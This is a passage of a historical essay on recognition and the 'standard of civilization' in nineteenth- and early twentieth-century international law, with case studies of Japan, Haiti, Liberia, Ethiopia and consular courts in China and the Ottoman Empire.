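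Recognition played little part in this theory. *A Conceptual History of Recognition in British International Legal Thought* finds scattered uses of the word in English legal writing from the sixteenth century on, but no extended discussion of it. German jurists began to debate the concept in the 1760s, as popes and emperors were losing their authority to confirm who was a legitimate ruler. After 1776 the jurists also had a new state to explain, the United States.

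### Wheaton's narrower law

When Wheaton largely confined the law of nations to Christian peoples in 1836, he relied mainly on different evidence: the treaties governments signed, the customs they followed and the decisions of their courts. Christian states had built up most of that practice among themselves. He concluded that no single law of nations covered the whole world, and that Muslim powers followed a different law in their dealings with one another and with Christians.

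Wheaton based his account of the law on practice, so he revised it when practice changed. Britain defeated China in the first Opium War in 1842 and imposed a treaty on it. In later editions Wheaton observed that Asian and African powers were giving up their own usages for those of Christendom, and noted that China had been compelled to acknowledge the equality of other nations. He had opened the law to outsiders, but only as they adopted European rules.

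He also divided sovereignty into two parts. A new state was sovereign over its own citizens and territory whether or not anyone recognized it, but it needed recognition to take part in the society of nations, and every other state was free to refuse. Oppenheim's theory later included the same requirement.

### From successful rebels to new members

British jurists took up recognition because of a commercial problem. After Spain's American colonies broke away, merchants in the City of London wanted to trade with them, and in 1824 the politician and lawyer James Mackintosh presented the merchants' petition to Parliament. He distinguished the former ruler's explicit acknowledgment of independence from "virtual" recognition, which a government gave through practical measures. Robert Phillimore, whose *Commentaries* of the 1850s contained the first systematic British treatment of recognition,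 cited the appointment of consuls as an example of such a measure.

In cases like these, lawyers were asking whether a rebellion had succeeded. William Harcourt, who wrote to *The Times* about the American Civil War under the name "Historicus", thought that "the only real test of independence is final success". On this view, which lawyers now call the declaratory theory, recognition only acknowledges a state that already exists. Hall took much the same position in 1880, writing that a community enters the family of states by right as soon as it shows the marks of a state, such as independence and exclusive control of its territory. He thought existing states had no right to withhold recognition, although each could judge for itself whether the community had those marks and was "likely to live".

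But Hall did not apply the rule to everyone. He noted that in rare cases "increasing civilisation" might bring a state within the law, though he still wanted proof that the state accepted that law. No one doubted that China was independent, but it lacked membership in international society, so a test for successful rebellions could not settle its position.

The Ottoman admission of 1856 had already raised this problem, but Phillimore and the Oxford jurist Travers Twiss did not change their accounts of recognition in response. In 1875 the Institute of International Law appointed a commission to study whether differences of belief made it impossible to admit "the Nations of the East" to the general community of international law. Twiss thought the Ottomans had been peers even before 1856, because European courts received their ambassadors. The Institute nevertheless framed the question as if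 Europeans already belonged to the community and everyone else had to apply.

### The consent of the members

Legal positivists hold that the law between states is whatever they have agreed to, which raises the question of whose agreement counts. In his *Chapters* of 1894, Westlake answered that it was the agreement of the society of states with European civilization. He thought a rule could be invoked against a member of that society without showing that the member had accepted it, as long as "the general consensus of opinion within the limits of European civilisation" supported the rule. A state could thus be bound without having agreed, while the opinions of people in China or Persia had no effect on the rules.

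Oppenheim based all international law on the consent of the Family of Nations, so a right under international law was something its members had agreed to respect. A state outside the family was not party to that agreement and could acquire rights only when the members extended the agreement to it by recognizing it. *A Conceptual History of Recognition* quotes his conclusion: "A State is and becomes an International Person through recognition only and exclusively." By an international person he meant a holder of rights and duties under international law.

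He accepted that an unrecognized state could have a people, a territory and a government, but held that the Family of Nations "takes no notice" of it. He also rejected the idea, common among earlier writers, that every state has fundamental rights to existence, independence and equality. In his view, any such rights came from the members' customs, so an outsider could not claim them simply because it was a state.

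Oppenheim acknowledged that many writers disagreed. Some argued that a state that broke away from an existing member, as Belgium had from the Netherlands, entered the family of nations by right. He replied that "the real facts of international life" contradicted this view.

To get from positivism to the constitutive theory, Oppenheim also needed to claim that existing members had agreed to decide on each newcomer separately. Even if international law rests entirely on their consent, they could have consented to a general rule that any community with a people, a territory and an effective government has the rights of a state. Hall, who also worked from state practice, found something close to that rule for secessions. Oppenheim himself accepted one general rule that benefited outsiders, which protected every state's land from occupation.

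### Treaties with peoples who had no standing

The theory caused most trouble in Africa, where European claims often rested on treaties with chiefs. Leopold II of Belgium was acquiring the Congo through a private body, the International Association of the Congo. His agent, the explorer Henry Morton Stanley, wrote that the Association had over 450 treaties and that the chiefs had freely transferred "their rights of sovereignty and of ownership" to it.

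Governments wanted to use the treaties against rival powers without accepting that the chiefs who signed them had any rights as states. But the treaties could transfer sovereignty only if the chiefs had it, and in that case their territories belonged to somebody under international law and no European power could treat them as open to occupation.

Twiss, who became an unofficial legal adviser to Leopold, wrote in 1883 that territorial sovereignty in the European sense was unknown on the banks of the Congo, so there were no local states to recognize. In the preface to his 1884 edition, he discussed private associations that accepted territory "with full rights of dominion" from African chiefs, and noted that chartered companies had validly done the same in the Far East. He thought such settlements could in time earn recognition as independent states. On this view, the chiefs could help create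 a new state by handing over their land, although their own communities did not count as states.

At the Berlin Conference, which opened in November 1884, the American delegate John Kasson proposed a way to make the practice consistent. He said that modern international law was coming to recognize the right of native tribes to dispose of themselves and their hereditary territory. He wanted the powers to require the inhabitants' voluntary consent to any occupation, unless the inhabitants had provoked the aggression. *The Invention of a Tradition*, Craven's study of Westlake's response to the conference, suggests that Kasson also wanted a rule based on native consent because it would strengthen the Association's claim. The United States had recognized the Association's flag in April 1884, but other governments doubted that a private enterprise could be a state.

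Westlake thought Kasson was mistaken. He accepted that a government could object to another's treatment of Africans, but he would not make Africans' consent a condition of valid title. He thought outsiders could rarely tell who in a tribe had authority to cede land, what formalities its customs required, or whether its ideas allowed a cession at all. Disputes over these questions, he thought, would cause the collisions between European powers that the conference was meant to prevent. He also held that people without a government of the kind he required had no sovereignty in the international sense, so they could not pass it on: "A stream cannot rise higher than its source." He thought a treaty could show that a power had treated the inhabitants humanely, and could give it a moral title to whatever property or power the inhabitants understood, but that full legal title came from occupation.

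Westlake still found uses for treaties, and praised one that Britain had made with the chiefs of the Makololo, in what is now Malawi. The chiefs promised peace, let British subjects travel and trade, accepted a British representative as judge of disputes, and agreed not to cede territory to any other power without Britain's consent. Westlake took the treaty as evidence that the Makololo understood they could not transfer sovereignty. Yet the last promise would have been pointless if they had nothing to cede. He resolved this by admitting them as a "domestic dependent nation", a term that the United States Supreme Court had used for the Cherokee in 1831. This gave them a standing only inside the British Empire.

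According to *A Conceptual History of Recognition*, Westlake aimed his rule against Portuguese jurists, who claimed that Portugal had acquired sovereignty through its own treaties with African peoples. The rule restricted Britain less, because Westlake also allowed for protectorates, in which a power excluded its rivals before taking full control. British delegates at Berlin had said that the inhabitants of a protectorate kept the right to their own country. Westlake called the arrangement a guardianship. Craven observes that this left the question of sovereignty open and served to justify a British practice that varied from place to place.

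Zanzibar shows what this could mean for an African ruler whom European governments did treat as a party to treaties. The sultanate had no official place at the conference, but it later joined the General Act, the agreement the powers had signed at Berlin, with a reservation that it did not accept the principle of free trade. Britain then made Zanzibar a protectorate, and in 1892 Britain withdrew the reservation.

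Other jurists rejected Westlake's solution. In the debate that followed Berlin, the German jurist Ferdinand von Martitz proposed an article to the Institute of International Law that would treat all territory outside the sovereignty or protection of the recognized states as *territorium nullius*, land under no sovereign, even if people lived there. The members unanimously rejected it. Édouard Engelhardt, a French diplomat, thought the basic practice was to occupy land with consent. Joseph Hornung of Geneva objected on anticolonial grounds, though he too wanted Europeans to act as tutors to Africans. Craven doubts the dispute mattered much in practice, since the powers were already dividing up Africa and jurists on both sides were trying to reconcile the partition with the rest of international law.

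Anghie (2012), in *Finding the peripheries*, argues that a law applicable to all states dates only from the end of the nineteenth century and spread mainly through imperial expansion. In his account, the jurists never resolved the contradiction over treaties. They brought non-European peoples into the law by several routes at once, including treaty-making, colonization, protectorates and the standard of civilization. *Is Another World Possible?* reports that he finds their reasoning about these routes inconsistent and incoherent, and their definitions circular. For example, they defined international society as the society of civilized states, then let its members decide which states were civilized.

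The case of the Makololo supports him. Westlake treated them as having enough legal personality to restrict their own freedom but not enough to refuse a British government. Anghie goes further and argues that lawyers developed many basic doctrines of international law to deal with colonial relations. The evidence from the Berlin Conference fits this only in part. Craven points out that the delegates barely discussed native sovereignty and mostly did not mention *terra nullius*. Jurists supplied much of the theory after the powers had acted.

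### How much positivism explains

The standard account is that natural lawyers applied the law of nations to the whole world and positivists later excluded most of it. C. H. Alexandrowicz, a Polish-born jurist who taught in Madras, made the strongest case for the first half of this account. In his 1967 history of the law of nations in the East Indies, he argued that between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries European governments and trading companies treated Asian rulers as sovereigns and made treaties with them as equals. He thought nineteenth-century lawyers then demoted these states to candidates for admission. The work of Grotius, the Dutch founder of much of the law of nations, is good evidence for Alexandrowicz's view. In 1609 Grotius denied that Portugal had title to Java and the Moluccas, arguing that they had their own kings, governments and laws.

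But Grotius was defending Dutch trade against a Portuguese monopoly, and recognizing Asian rulers helped his case. European traders of the time were seldom strong enough to dictate to large Asian states, so treaties on equal terms can reflect a balance of power as much as a belief in equality.

The political theorist Jennifer Pitts, in *Boundaries of the International* (2018), agrees that the law of nations became narrower, but finds more disagreement in both the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Eighteenth-century Europeans commonly described the Ottomans as too alien to be full members of their legal community, even though European governments had long made treaties with them. In the 1780s, when the politician Edmund Burke led the impeachment of Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, he had to insist that Indian princes had standing under the law of nations. Some Victorians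 also dissented from the narrower view. The writer Francis Newman, for instance, argued that the Indian principalities were independent states to which Britain had treaty obligations.

Pitts also shows how Vattel's universal theory could serve empires. He described a state as a self-governing community of citizens, which obscured the fact that some of Europe's most important powers were global empires. Other natural lawyers had directly supported conquest. In the 1530s the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria, with whom Anghie begins his history, argued that the peoples of the Americas truly owned their land, but that natural law bound them too, so Spain could justly make war on them if they denied Spaniards the natural right to travel and trade.

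In *Becoming International* (2023), the political scientist Jens Bartelson dates the division between Europe and the rest to long before the positivists. He argues that European rulers who competed for universal monarchy in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries turned their ambitions overseas, and that their writers came to distinguish a system of states in Europe from an outer arena of colonial empires. If he is right, Asian and American peoples were already in a separate category when Vattel wrote. But *Is Another World Possible?* criticizes him for leaving out the Ottomans and for showing little interest in legal practice. Alexandrowicz drew his evidence from treaties, so a history of European ideas cannot refute him.

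Two kinds of lawyer don't fit the second half of the story. Lorimer believed in natural law but still graded humanity into three zones, more rigidly than most positivists did. Lawyers who studied state practice could find evidence for including outsiders in some treaties. Georg Friedrich von Martens, an early collector of treaties who based his work on what states had agreed, routinely treated the Ottoman Empire as a European power. Phillimore cited eighteenth-century treaties with African kingdoms as proof that European states had acknowledged them as legal communities.

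Craven suggests another explanation, that nineteenth-century lawyers came to think of law as the product of a particular society's history, much like its language. They took this idea from the German Historical School, whose leading figure, Savigny, wrote that law grows with a people. If international law had grown out of European life, then peoples who had not shared that history did not share the law. Westlake reasoned this way, and so did Oppenheim, who called international law "a product of modern Christian civilisation". Craven doubts that Westlake was a positivist in the usual sense, since Westlake gave neither the state nor sovereignty a central place. The historical argument explains better than positivism why lawyers drew the line around European civilization.

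Positivism explains how much power the members had over applicants, though it does not by itself explain who was left outside. Lorimer thought his conditions bound the members too, so he could complain that they had wrongly admitted Turkey and were excluding China from conferences without just grounds. Under Oppenheim's positivist theory, a refusal might be unwise or unkind, but it could not be unlawful.

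### The declaratory answer

At Montevideo in 1933, the governments of the Americas rejected both the language of civilization and Oppenheim's view that a state's rights come from recognition. In Article 3 of their convention, they declared that the political existence of a state "is independent of recognition by the other states". Even before recognition, a state had the right to defend its independence, organize itself and make its own laws. Article 6 made recognition unconditional and irrevocable. Oppenheim thought the powers could attach terms to their recognition of Serbia and Romania in 1878, but that rule would have prevented it.

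The two theories disagree about whether it is lawful to attack a community that governs itself but that other states do not recognize. Under the constitutive theory the attack violates none of the community's rights, while under the declaratory theory it is unlawful, and neighboring states have duties toward the community whether or not they have exchanged ambassadors with it. The constitutive theory also has trouble when only some governments recognize a state, since the state then seems to be an international person for some and not for others. Most lawyers today prefer the declaratory view. Hersch Lauterpacht, who held Oppenheim's old chair at Cambridge, tried to combine the two theories in 1947. He accepted that recognition creates a state's international personality, but argued that governments have a legal duty to grant it once the facts of statehood are present.

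The declaratory theory leaves existing members with more power than its wording suggests. Each government still decides for itself whether a community meets the criteria, as Hall had said. A state that others refuse to recognize may have rights under the theory but still be unable to open embassies or have its courts' judgments accepted abroad. The Montevideo criteria also require the capacity to enter into relations with other states. In 1933 European governments conducted the foreign relations of nearly all of Africa, so most of its peoples could not meet that condition, whatever governments they had before the treaties and occupations of the 1880s.

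## Was the standard really about reciprocity, race or power?

Oppenheim's theory let existing members reject an applicant for any reason, so it cannot explain why they accepted some states and kept others waiting. Historians have offered three main explanations. Members may have needed partners who could protect foreigners and keep agreements. The requirements may have disguised a ranking of peoples by race. Or "civilization" may have had no fixed meaning, so strong states could use the word to justify whatever suited them.

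### Partners who could keep agreements

Georg Schwarzenberger, a German-born international lawyer in London, gave the plainest version of the functional explanation in a 1955 essay. He thought the test was usually whether a government was stable enough to make binding commitments and was able and willing to protect the lives, liberty and property of foreigners. Hedley Bull, a leading member of the English School, put more weight on reciprocity. A government that protects foreign envoys and merchants expects the same for its own, and Bull argued that European states could hardly have given full membership to communities that could not return its benefits.

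Gong thought the standard met two needs. As Lai summarizes him in *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, Europeans wanted to protect their people in sometimes hostile places, and lawyers wanted a principle for deciding which countries had rights under international law.

The functional explanation accounts well for most of Gong's list. European complaints were often specific and reasonable. In 1784 a gunner on the British ship *Lady Hughes* accidentally killed two Chinese while firing a salute near Canton, and Chinese officials had him strangled. After that, British traders could want a different court for reasons unrelated to race. But the explanation works less well for monogamy, which had little to do with protecting trade.

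### A ranking of peoples

The strict form of the racial explanation is that no non-white society could qualify, whatever it did. The looser form is that race determined how much a government had to prove, so only non-European states had to show that they deserved to belong. Lorimer's lists are good evidence for both forms, because he put European settlers and the indigenous people of the same colony in different zones.

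Anghie makes a related argument about cultural difference, which Chiam (2006) summarizes in a review of his book *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law*. In what he calls the "dynamic of difference", lawyers establish a gap between two cultures, then develop techniques for making the "aberrant" society normal. European practice sets the universal standard, so only the other society has to change. Chiam finds the argument powerful but doubts Anghie's claim that it isn't deterministic, since in his account even attempts to escape the colonial pattern end up repeating it. That makes the account hard to test against particular cases.

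### Vague words and strong states

Lai argues that the standard of civilization did not function as a standard. He objects that Gong makes admission look like an orderly legal process with clear requirements. The lawyers could not agree on the requirements or even on the procedure. Thomas Walker, an English lawyer, defined international law as the law of civilized nations and then called civilization "purely relative". Lai follows Koskenniemi in thinking that diplomats negotiated each country's status case by case, so the lawyers had no rule to discover. He calls the language of civilization "window dressing for power politics".

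Some people at the time also thought the standard was about power. In March 1873 Bismarck gave a dinner in Berlin for leading Japanese ministers touring the West under Lord Iwakura. He told them that great powers used international law when it helped them and force when it didn't. Five years later the Japanese writer Fukuzawa Yukichi concluded that a hundred volumes of international law were worth less than a cannon.

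The three explanations imply different things about who should have gained standing and who should have lost it.

| Explanation | A state should gain standing when | A member should lose standing when |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | It protects foreigners and keeps its treaties | It stops doing so |
| Racial (looser form) | It offers much more proof than a white-governed state would need | Hardly ever, if it is white-governed |
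| Power | It becomes strong, or a strong state finds its admission useful | It can no longer resist stronger states |

Tzouvala thinks that two arguments that seem opposed worked together. Her "logic of improvement" is the promise of equal standing after capitalist reforms, and her "logic of biology" is the claim that some unchangeable difference rules out equal standing. She traces both to the way capitalism spread. Investors and merchants needed similar laws everywhere, but they also profited from keeping some regions subordinate. This explains why one lawyer could tell Japan to reform while another told Turkey that reform was pointless. But both admission and refusal fit her account, so the useful evidence is what governments asked for in return for admission.

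### Japan

By the 1890s, Japan had done nearly everything Europeans asked. It had a constitution modeled on Prussia's, and foreign experts had helped it draft new legal codes. On July 16, 1894, Britain agreed to give up its consular courts in Japan in five years. Japan declared war on China about two weeks later.

Japanese officials treated the war as a test of Japan's compliance with international law. The army's legal adviser, Ariga Nagao, published an account of it in French, and the navy's, Takahashi Sakue, published one in English. Both contrasted Japan's care for prisoners and civilians with China's conduct. They had the most difficulty explaining Port Arthur, where Japanese troops killed civilians for days after taking the town in November 1894. According to Lai, Japan bribed newspapers to limit the damage.

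Thomas Holland, professor of international law at Oxford, rejected the excuses and described the killing of women and children as "in cold blood". But he treated it as an exception, and concluded that Japan had otherwise followed the laws of war in a way worthy of the most civilized nations of western Europe. He thought that before the war Japan had been "admitted on probation", while China was only a candidate. China got no such allowance after the attack on the legations in 1900. The German jurist Georg Jellinek then argued that China had never really accepted international law, and that the foreign powers' campaign against it was political rather than legal.

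All three explanations can be made to fit the cases of Japan and China. If the standard was about reciprocity, Japan qualified because it had reformed its courts and protected Europeans, whereas China had let its soldiers attack diplomats. The massacre at Port Arthur did not make Japan a riskier partner for Britain, because the victims were Chinese. Power could also explain the difference, since Japan won its war against China. Britain signed its treaty with Japan before that victory, which makes it harder to argue that winning earned Japan its place, although Britain also had reason to want a friendly Japan as a counterweight to Russia. Japan's admission disproves the strict racial explanation, but it fits the looser one, since Japan had to rebuild its legal system first. Even after admitting Japan, the other powers rejected its proposal for a racial equality clause in 1919.

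Lai's own evidence also shows that power was not the only factor. He points out that the Chinese and Japanese fleets had similar total tonnage, and that China lost a second contest, over how Europeans understood the war, because it had almost nobody who could argue its case in European legal terms. Legal argument would have mattered less if the language of civilization had been only rhetoric.

### Haiti

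Haiti declared independence in January 1804, after former slaves and free people of color had defeated Napoleon's army. France recognized it in 1825. Britain and the Netherlands did so implicitly in 1826, and the United States waited until 1862.

The early delay in recognizing Haiti has explanations other than race. Its new ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of most of the remaining French colonists in 1804, and the constitution of 1805 barred whites from owning land. Henry Christophe, who later ruled the north, confiscated American merchant ships. Tropics of Meta's *A New Look at Haiti's Struggle for International Recognition* (2015) also points to a legal obstacle. France had never signed away its title to the colony, as Britain had done with the United States in 1783, so a government that recognized Haiti risked offending France.

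Despite this, foreigners still did business in Haiti. The historian Julia Gaffield, in *Layers of Recognition* (2014), argues that governments compromised between recognition and refusal. Merchants and officials stayed in contact with Haiti while their governments withheld full diplomatic standing. Wassell, in *The "De Facto" Governors of Haiti*, shows how important the trade was to the United States. When Congress debated a ban in 1805 and 1806, Senator Samuel Smith warned it would cost at least $200,000 a year in revenue. Senator Samuel White said the Haitians were "de facto the governors of the country". Congress passed the ban anyway, and it lasted until 1809. After Haiti reunited in 1820 under Jean-Pierre Boyer, its share of American exports rose from 0.9 to 5.2 percent in one year.

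The terms on which France recognized Haiti depended a good deal on power. In July 1825, with French warships offshore, Boyer agreed to pay 150 million francs to compensate the former colonists, many of whom had owned slaves, and to charge French goods half the usual duty. Haiti borrowed 30 million francs from French banks to begin paying, and France later cut the total to 90 million. According to Age of Revolutions' *A Commercial (Neo)Colony?* (2022), French merchants and shippers had hoped since the end of the Napoleonic Wars that trade with Haiti would revive their business. Brazil, also a former colony, agreed in the same year to pay Portugal two million pounds for recognition.

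How the United States behaved separates the explanations. It recognized several of Spain's former colonies in 1822, long before Spain gave up its claims, so an unresolved claim did not by itself prevent recognition. It recognized Brazil in 1824, less than two years after independence. France dropped its objection to recognizing Haiti in 1825, but the United States waited another 37 years. President John Quincy Adams explained the delay in 1826 by saying that Haiti had granted France a tariff concession that no truly independent state would accept. Yet recognition by France, the one power with a claim to the country, ought to have strengthened Haiti's case.

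Southern politicians had a different reason. They feared that Haiti would inspire the people they enslaved, and senators had already invoked its influence in the 1820 debates over extending slavery. From 1838 on, abolitionists petitioned Congress to recognize Haiti, partly to get around a rule against discussing slavery. The United States recognized Haiti only after most of the slave states had seceded and their members had left Congress. A functional test cannot explain that timing, and neither can Haiti's weakness, since the United States had recognized Central America, which was also weak, in 1824.

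Gaffield later argued that the Haitian Revolution led to a "racialization of international law". In the abstract of her article, she adds that Haiti's leaders helped shape international definitions of sovereignty by contesting their unequal treatment (ESIL Interest Group History of International Law, 2021). They had some success, and by the end of the century Haiti was a full member of international society. When Haiti imprisoned the American debtor Van Bokkelen, the United States asked for equal treatment in Haitian courts rather than a court of its own.

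### Liberia and Ethiopia

Liberia is a clearer test of how race affected recognition, because its founders had the customs Europeans wanted. Black settlers from the United States, sent by a private colonization society, had lived there since the 1820s. They spoke English, were mostly Protestant, and adopted a constitution modeled on the American one when they declared independence in 1847. Britain recognized Liberia in 1848 and France in 1852. The United States waited until 1862, then sent diplomats to Liberia and Haiti under the same law.

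Britain, then, did not disqualify a government for being run by Black people, provided that it traded and kept order in a familiar way. But recognizing Liberia did not mean accepting African institutions, because the settlers ruled a much larger indigenous population and long denied it citizenship. Membership also did little to protect Liberian land. In the 1880s and 1890s Britain and France took over territory that Liberia claimed on either side.

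Liberia also shows what could happen to a Black-governed member that failed the test. In 1930 an international commission found that Liberian officials had used soldiers to round up laborers and had shipped many of them to the Spanish island of Fernando Po. The president resigned. Britain and the United States withheld recognition from his successor's government until the mid-1930s. The League of Nations proposed to put foreign advisers in charge of much of the administration, but Liberia refused. Nobody proposed foreign advisers for Spain, although the laborers had worked for planters in its colony.

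Ethiopia had to rely more on force. Its army defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896, and Italy recognized its independence later that year. Ethiopia joined the League on September 28, 1923, with French support. Britain had doubts because slavery was still legal in Ethiopia and guns moved freely across its borders. Before the Assembly voted, Ethiopia signed a declaration accepting international obligations on slavery and the arms trade. It also promised to give the League's Council information on both and to consider the Council's recommendations.

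A strictly functional test would have kept Ethiopia out until its government controlled the slave trade, and a strictly racial one would have kept it out permanently. Power explains its admission better, since victory at Adwa had kept Ethiopia out of European hands and France wanted to limit British influence in the region. Tzouvala's account fits only in part, because the declaration did not require commercial codes or property law.

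The conditions themselves do not single out Africans. The League also obtained declarations about minorities from Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia soon after they joined in 1921. But Italy, which had just annexed the German-speaking South Tyrol, accepted no such obligation. *Institutions for the common good*, a study of international protection, finds that governments in each era chose to protect certain classes of people and deliberately ignored others. Around 1923, whether a group was protected depended a good deal on whether it lived under a great power.

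In 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia, arguing that Ethiopia had broken its promises on slavery and no longer deserved the rights of a League member. The League's Council found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. Members imposed limited sanctions, but lifted them in 1936 after Italy had conquered Ethiopia, partly by using poison gas. Italy kept its seat until it withdrew in 1937.

### Members that failed the test

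White-governed states often failed to meet the standards they set for others. After white miners killed 28 Chinese at Rock Springs, Wyoming, in 1885, a grand jury indicted nobody, and Congress paid compensation without admitting liability. China, by contrast, had executed men it held responsible for the Tianjin killings of 1870.

Members could also fail to protect one another's citizens. In 1891 a mob in New Orleans broke into the city jail and killed eleven men of Italian origin, some of them still Italian subjects. When Italy protested, the federal government replied that murder was a matter for Louisiana. Europeans saw it as a serious defect in China that a provincial governor could ignore a treaty signed in the capital, but Italy did not demand its own court in New Orleans. It withdrew its minister and sent one back after accepting about $25,000 in compensation.

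Russia refused for decades to treat American Jews like other American visitors, despite a commercial treaty of 1832. In 1911 Congress pressed to end the treaty, and President Taft gave notice. Russia lost a trade agreement, but no textbook writer demoted it to China's rank, even though its own Jewish subjects had by then suffered several waves of pogroms. Romania promised religious equality in return for recognition, then offered most of its Jews citizenship only one at a time, by act of parliament. The powers recognized it anyway in 1880. They never used the breach to justify intervening, though Oppenheim thought it gave them the right.

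Members did sometimes punish one another. After 1917 most governments refused for years to recognize the Bolsheviks, who had repudiated Russia's debts and seized foreign property. In 1919 the victors justified taking Germany's colonies partly by its record as a colonial ruler. These cases support the functional explanation up to a point, since the Bolsheviks had broken promises that mattered to foreigners. But the powers punished both countries without reclassifying Russians or Germans as half-civilized.

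Small members had little to retaliate with, which weakens one possible defense of the functional explanation. On this view, members had no need to demote one another because Italy could recall its minister or the United States could cancel a treaty, and the fear of such steps kept most governments in line. An entry test was necessary only for states whose behavior was unknown. But Montenegro, a principality with perhaps 200,000 people, could not have punished a great power, and the powers still recognized it fully in 1878 while keeping their courts in China. China's weakness cannot explain why the powers treated it differently from Montenegro, which was European and Christian.

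### What a functional test would have required

A purely functional test would have applied to existing members as well as candidates, and demoted those that failed it. A state that repeatedly failed to punish mobs for killing foreigners would have had to accept foreign courts until it could prosecute the killers. The test would also have left out marriage customs and needed a published threshold, so that a government could know when it had done enough.

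A standard based on reciprocity would also have worked in both directions. Britain tried its own subjects in Shanghai, but China could not try Chinese subjects in London or San Francisco, however the local courts treated them. A reciprocal arrangement was possible. Under an 1871 treaty, China and Japan each allowed the other's consuls to try their own nationals, until the two countries went to war in 1894.

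Lawyers eventually showed that they could write most of the test without mentioning civilization. In 1947 Lauterpacht made recognition depend on an independent government with effective authority over a defined territory. *Standards of Civilization in the Post-European Global Order* (2021) quotes his statement that modern international law "knows of no distinction" between civilized and uncivilized states for this purpose. Hall had already applied much the same conditions to breakaway states in 1880. Under Lauterpacht's test, a government could no longer refuse recognition because of a community's religion or family life.

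## What happened to states judged half-civilized?

By the time Lauterpacht dropped civilization from the test for recognition, the states in Lorimer's middle zone had lived with foreign consular courts for generations. Treaties also limited the duties most of these states could charge at their own ports. Critics came to call these agreements unequal treaties, because they placed the main obligations on one side and European governments had often obtained them by war or the threat of it. Lai, in *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, found that Western lawyers asked whether anyone had used duress or false statements to conclude a treaty with China, but ignored the gap in military strength behind all the treaties.

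### An unpaid debt in Shanghai

Extraterritoriality rested on the rule that a plaintiff sued in the court of the defendant's country, under that country's law. If a Chinese merchant sold silk to a British firm in Shanghai in 1880 and the firm did not pay, he went first to the British consulate. The trade regulations of 1843 required the consul to listen to a Chinese complaint against a British subject and try to settle it "in a friendly manner" (quoted in Tait Slys, *Extraterritorial Consular Jurisdiction in China*, 2014).

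If the consul failed, the merchant had to sue in the British Supreme Court for China and Japan, in Shanghai. Edmund Hornby, formerly Britain's judge in Istanbul, had opened the court in 1865. A British judge heard the case and applied English law. Under a convention of 1876, a Chinese official could attend and protest if he thought the proceedings unfair, but he had no say in the judgment. The loser could appeal to the Privy Council in London.

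In a smaller port, the merchant would have taken the case to the local consul first and appealed to Shanghai. Kayaoglu, in *Legal Imperialism* (2010), points out that the consul was an executive official rather than a judge, and that in the early years his court denied even British subjects many of the rights they had at home.

If the merchant owed money to the firm, the firm sued him in the Shanghai Mixed Court, where a Chinese magistrate sat with a British assessor. The British consul Harry Parkes set up the court in 1864 for the International Settlement, the part of the city that foreigners governed. Much of its work was petty crime among the Settlement's Chinese residents. In 1868 a British official wrote with astonishment that it heard ten times as many cases in a year as the British Supreme Court "in all its branches". The assessor's power depended largely on the two men on the bench.

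| Defendant | Court in Shanghai | Law | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| British subject | British Supreme Court | English | Privy Council, London |
| American citizen | Consular court; from 1906, the United States Court for China | American | From 1906, a federal court in California |
| Chinese resident of the Settlement | Mixed Court | Chinese, in principle | The chief local Chinese official, sitting with a consul |

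If an Englishman, a Frenchman and an American jointly owed money to a silk merchant in China, he had to bring three lawsuits, which could end in three different ways. China complained about this in a memorandum to the Paris peace conference of 1919, which Tait Slys summarizes. No court could compel a witness of another nationality to appear, or punish him if he lied. When a foreigner committed a crime inland, Chinese officials had to hand him to the nearest consul, who might be hundreds of miles from the evidence. The consul had to both judge his countrymen and protect their interests, although Europeans had faulted Chinese magistrates for combining justice with administration in the same way.

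Criminal cases caused the most anger. In October 1886 the British freighter *Normanton* sank off the coast of Japan. The British officers and crew escaped in the lifeboats, and all the Japanese passengers drowned. Kayaoglu reports that the British court at Hyogo cleared the crew of misconduct, although similar cases with European passengers often ended in convictions. After protests across Japan, another British court sentenced the captain to three months in prison. Two decades later, the American court in Shanghai tried Henry Demenil, who had killed a Tibetan Buddhist lama in Yunnan. The judge acquitted him, blaming the killing on a "nervous condition" caused partly by mountain air and loneliness.

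By 1926 foreign governments ran about 120 consular courts in China. Japan, which had rid itself of foreign courts at home in 1899, had the most, with 35. Britain had 26, and France and the United States had 18 each.

### How an Ottoman privilege became an imposition

The British claimed exemption from Chinese law before they had any treaty with China. In 1833 Parliament authorized a British court there without asking the emperor. After the Opium War, China signed a treaty that the Chinese diplomat Wellington Koo later called "merely an official recognition" of a practice Britain had already established. In the Ottoman Empire, the exemption was much older and began as a favor.

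The Ottoman agreements were called capitulations, from the Latin for "chapters". According to Tait Slys's *Extraterritorial Consular Jurisdiction in the Ottoman Empire*, they were at first voluntary grants from a strong sultan to foreign merchants, such as those of Venice. The empire already let its Christian and Jewish subjects live largely under their own religious laws, so letting foreigners settle disputes among themselves was a small step. An early grant to a king, rather than to merchants or a city, was the one to the king of France in 1535, though historians doubt that the sultan ever ratified it.

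In 1740 Sultan Mahmud I gave France a fuller text, in which he styled himself emperor of powerful emperors and the shadow of God on earth. It covered three situations:

- In a dispute between French subjects, including a killing, the French ambassador or consul decided by French custom.
- In a dispute between a French merchant and an Ottoman subject, the local judge decided, but only with a French interpreter present.
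- In a dispute between foreigners of different nations, their ambassadors decided, unless both sides chose an Ottoman court.

The Ottoman government thus kept the cases that affected its own people. It could also withdraw the privilege, because by Ottoman custom a grant lapsed when the sultan died, and his successor could refuse to renew it for a nation that had abused it. In the late eighteenth century, European governments began to insist that the capitulations were treaties, which neither side could end without the other's consent.

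European powers then extended their legal privileges in the Ottoman Empire. Consular courts took over cases in which an Ottoman subject accused a foreigner, and some Ottoman subjects claimed a foreign nationality to avoid the local courts. In *Rex v. Lawson* in 1912, a British judge in the empire accepted that Ottoman courts heard such complaints by custom, but ruled that the custom had not cancelled Britain's treaty privileges. Under the 1740 agreement with France, a local judge would have tried a similar dispute with a Frenchman.

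The early sultans had treated consular jurisdiction as a courtesy to guests, but nineteenth-century European diplomats defended it as protection from Ottoman law. Hornby wrote in a report on the empire that "nobody knows the law, which is about to be applied", because judges pieced it together from the Koran and the commercial code.

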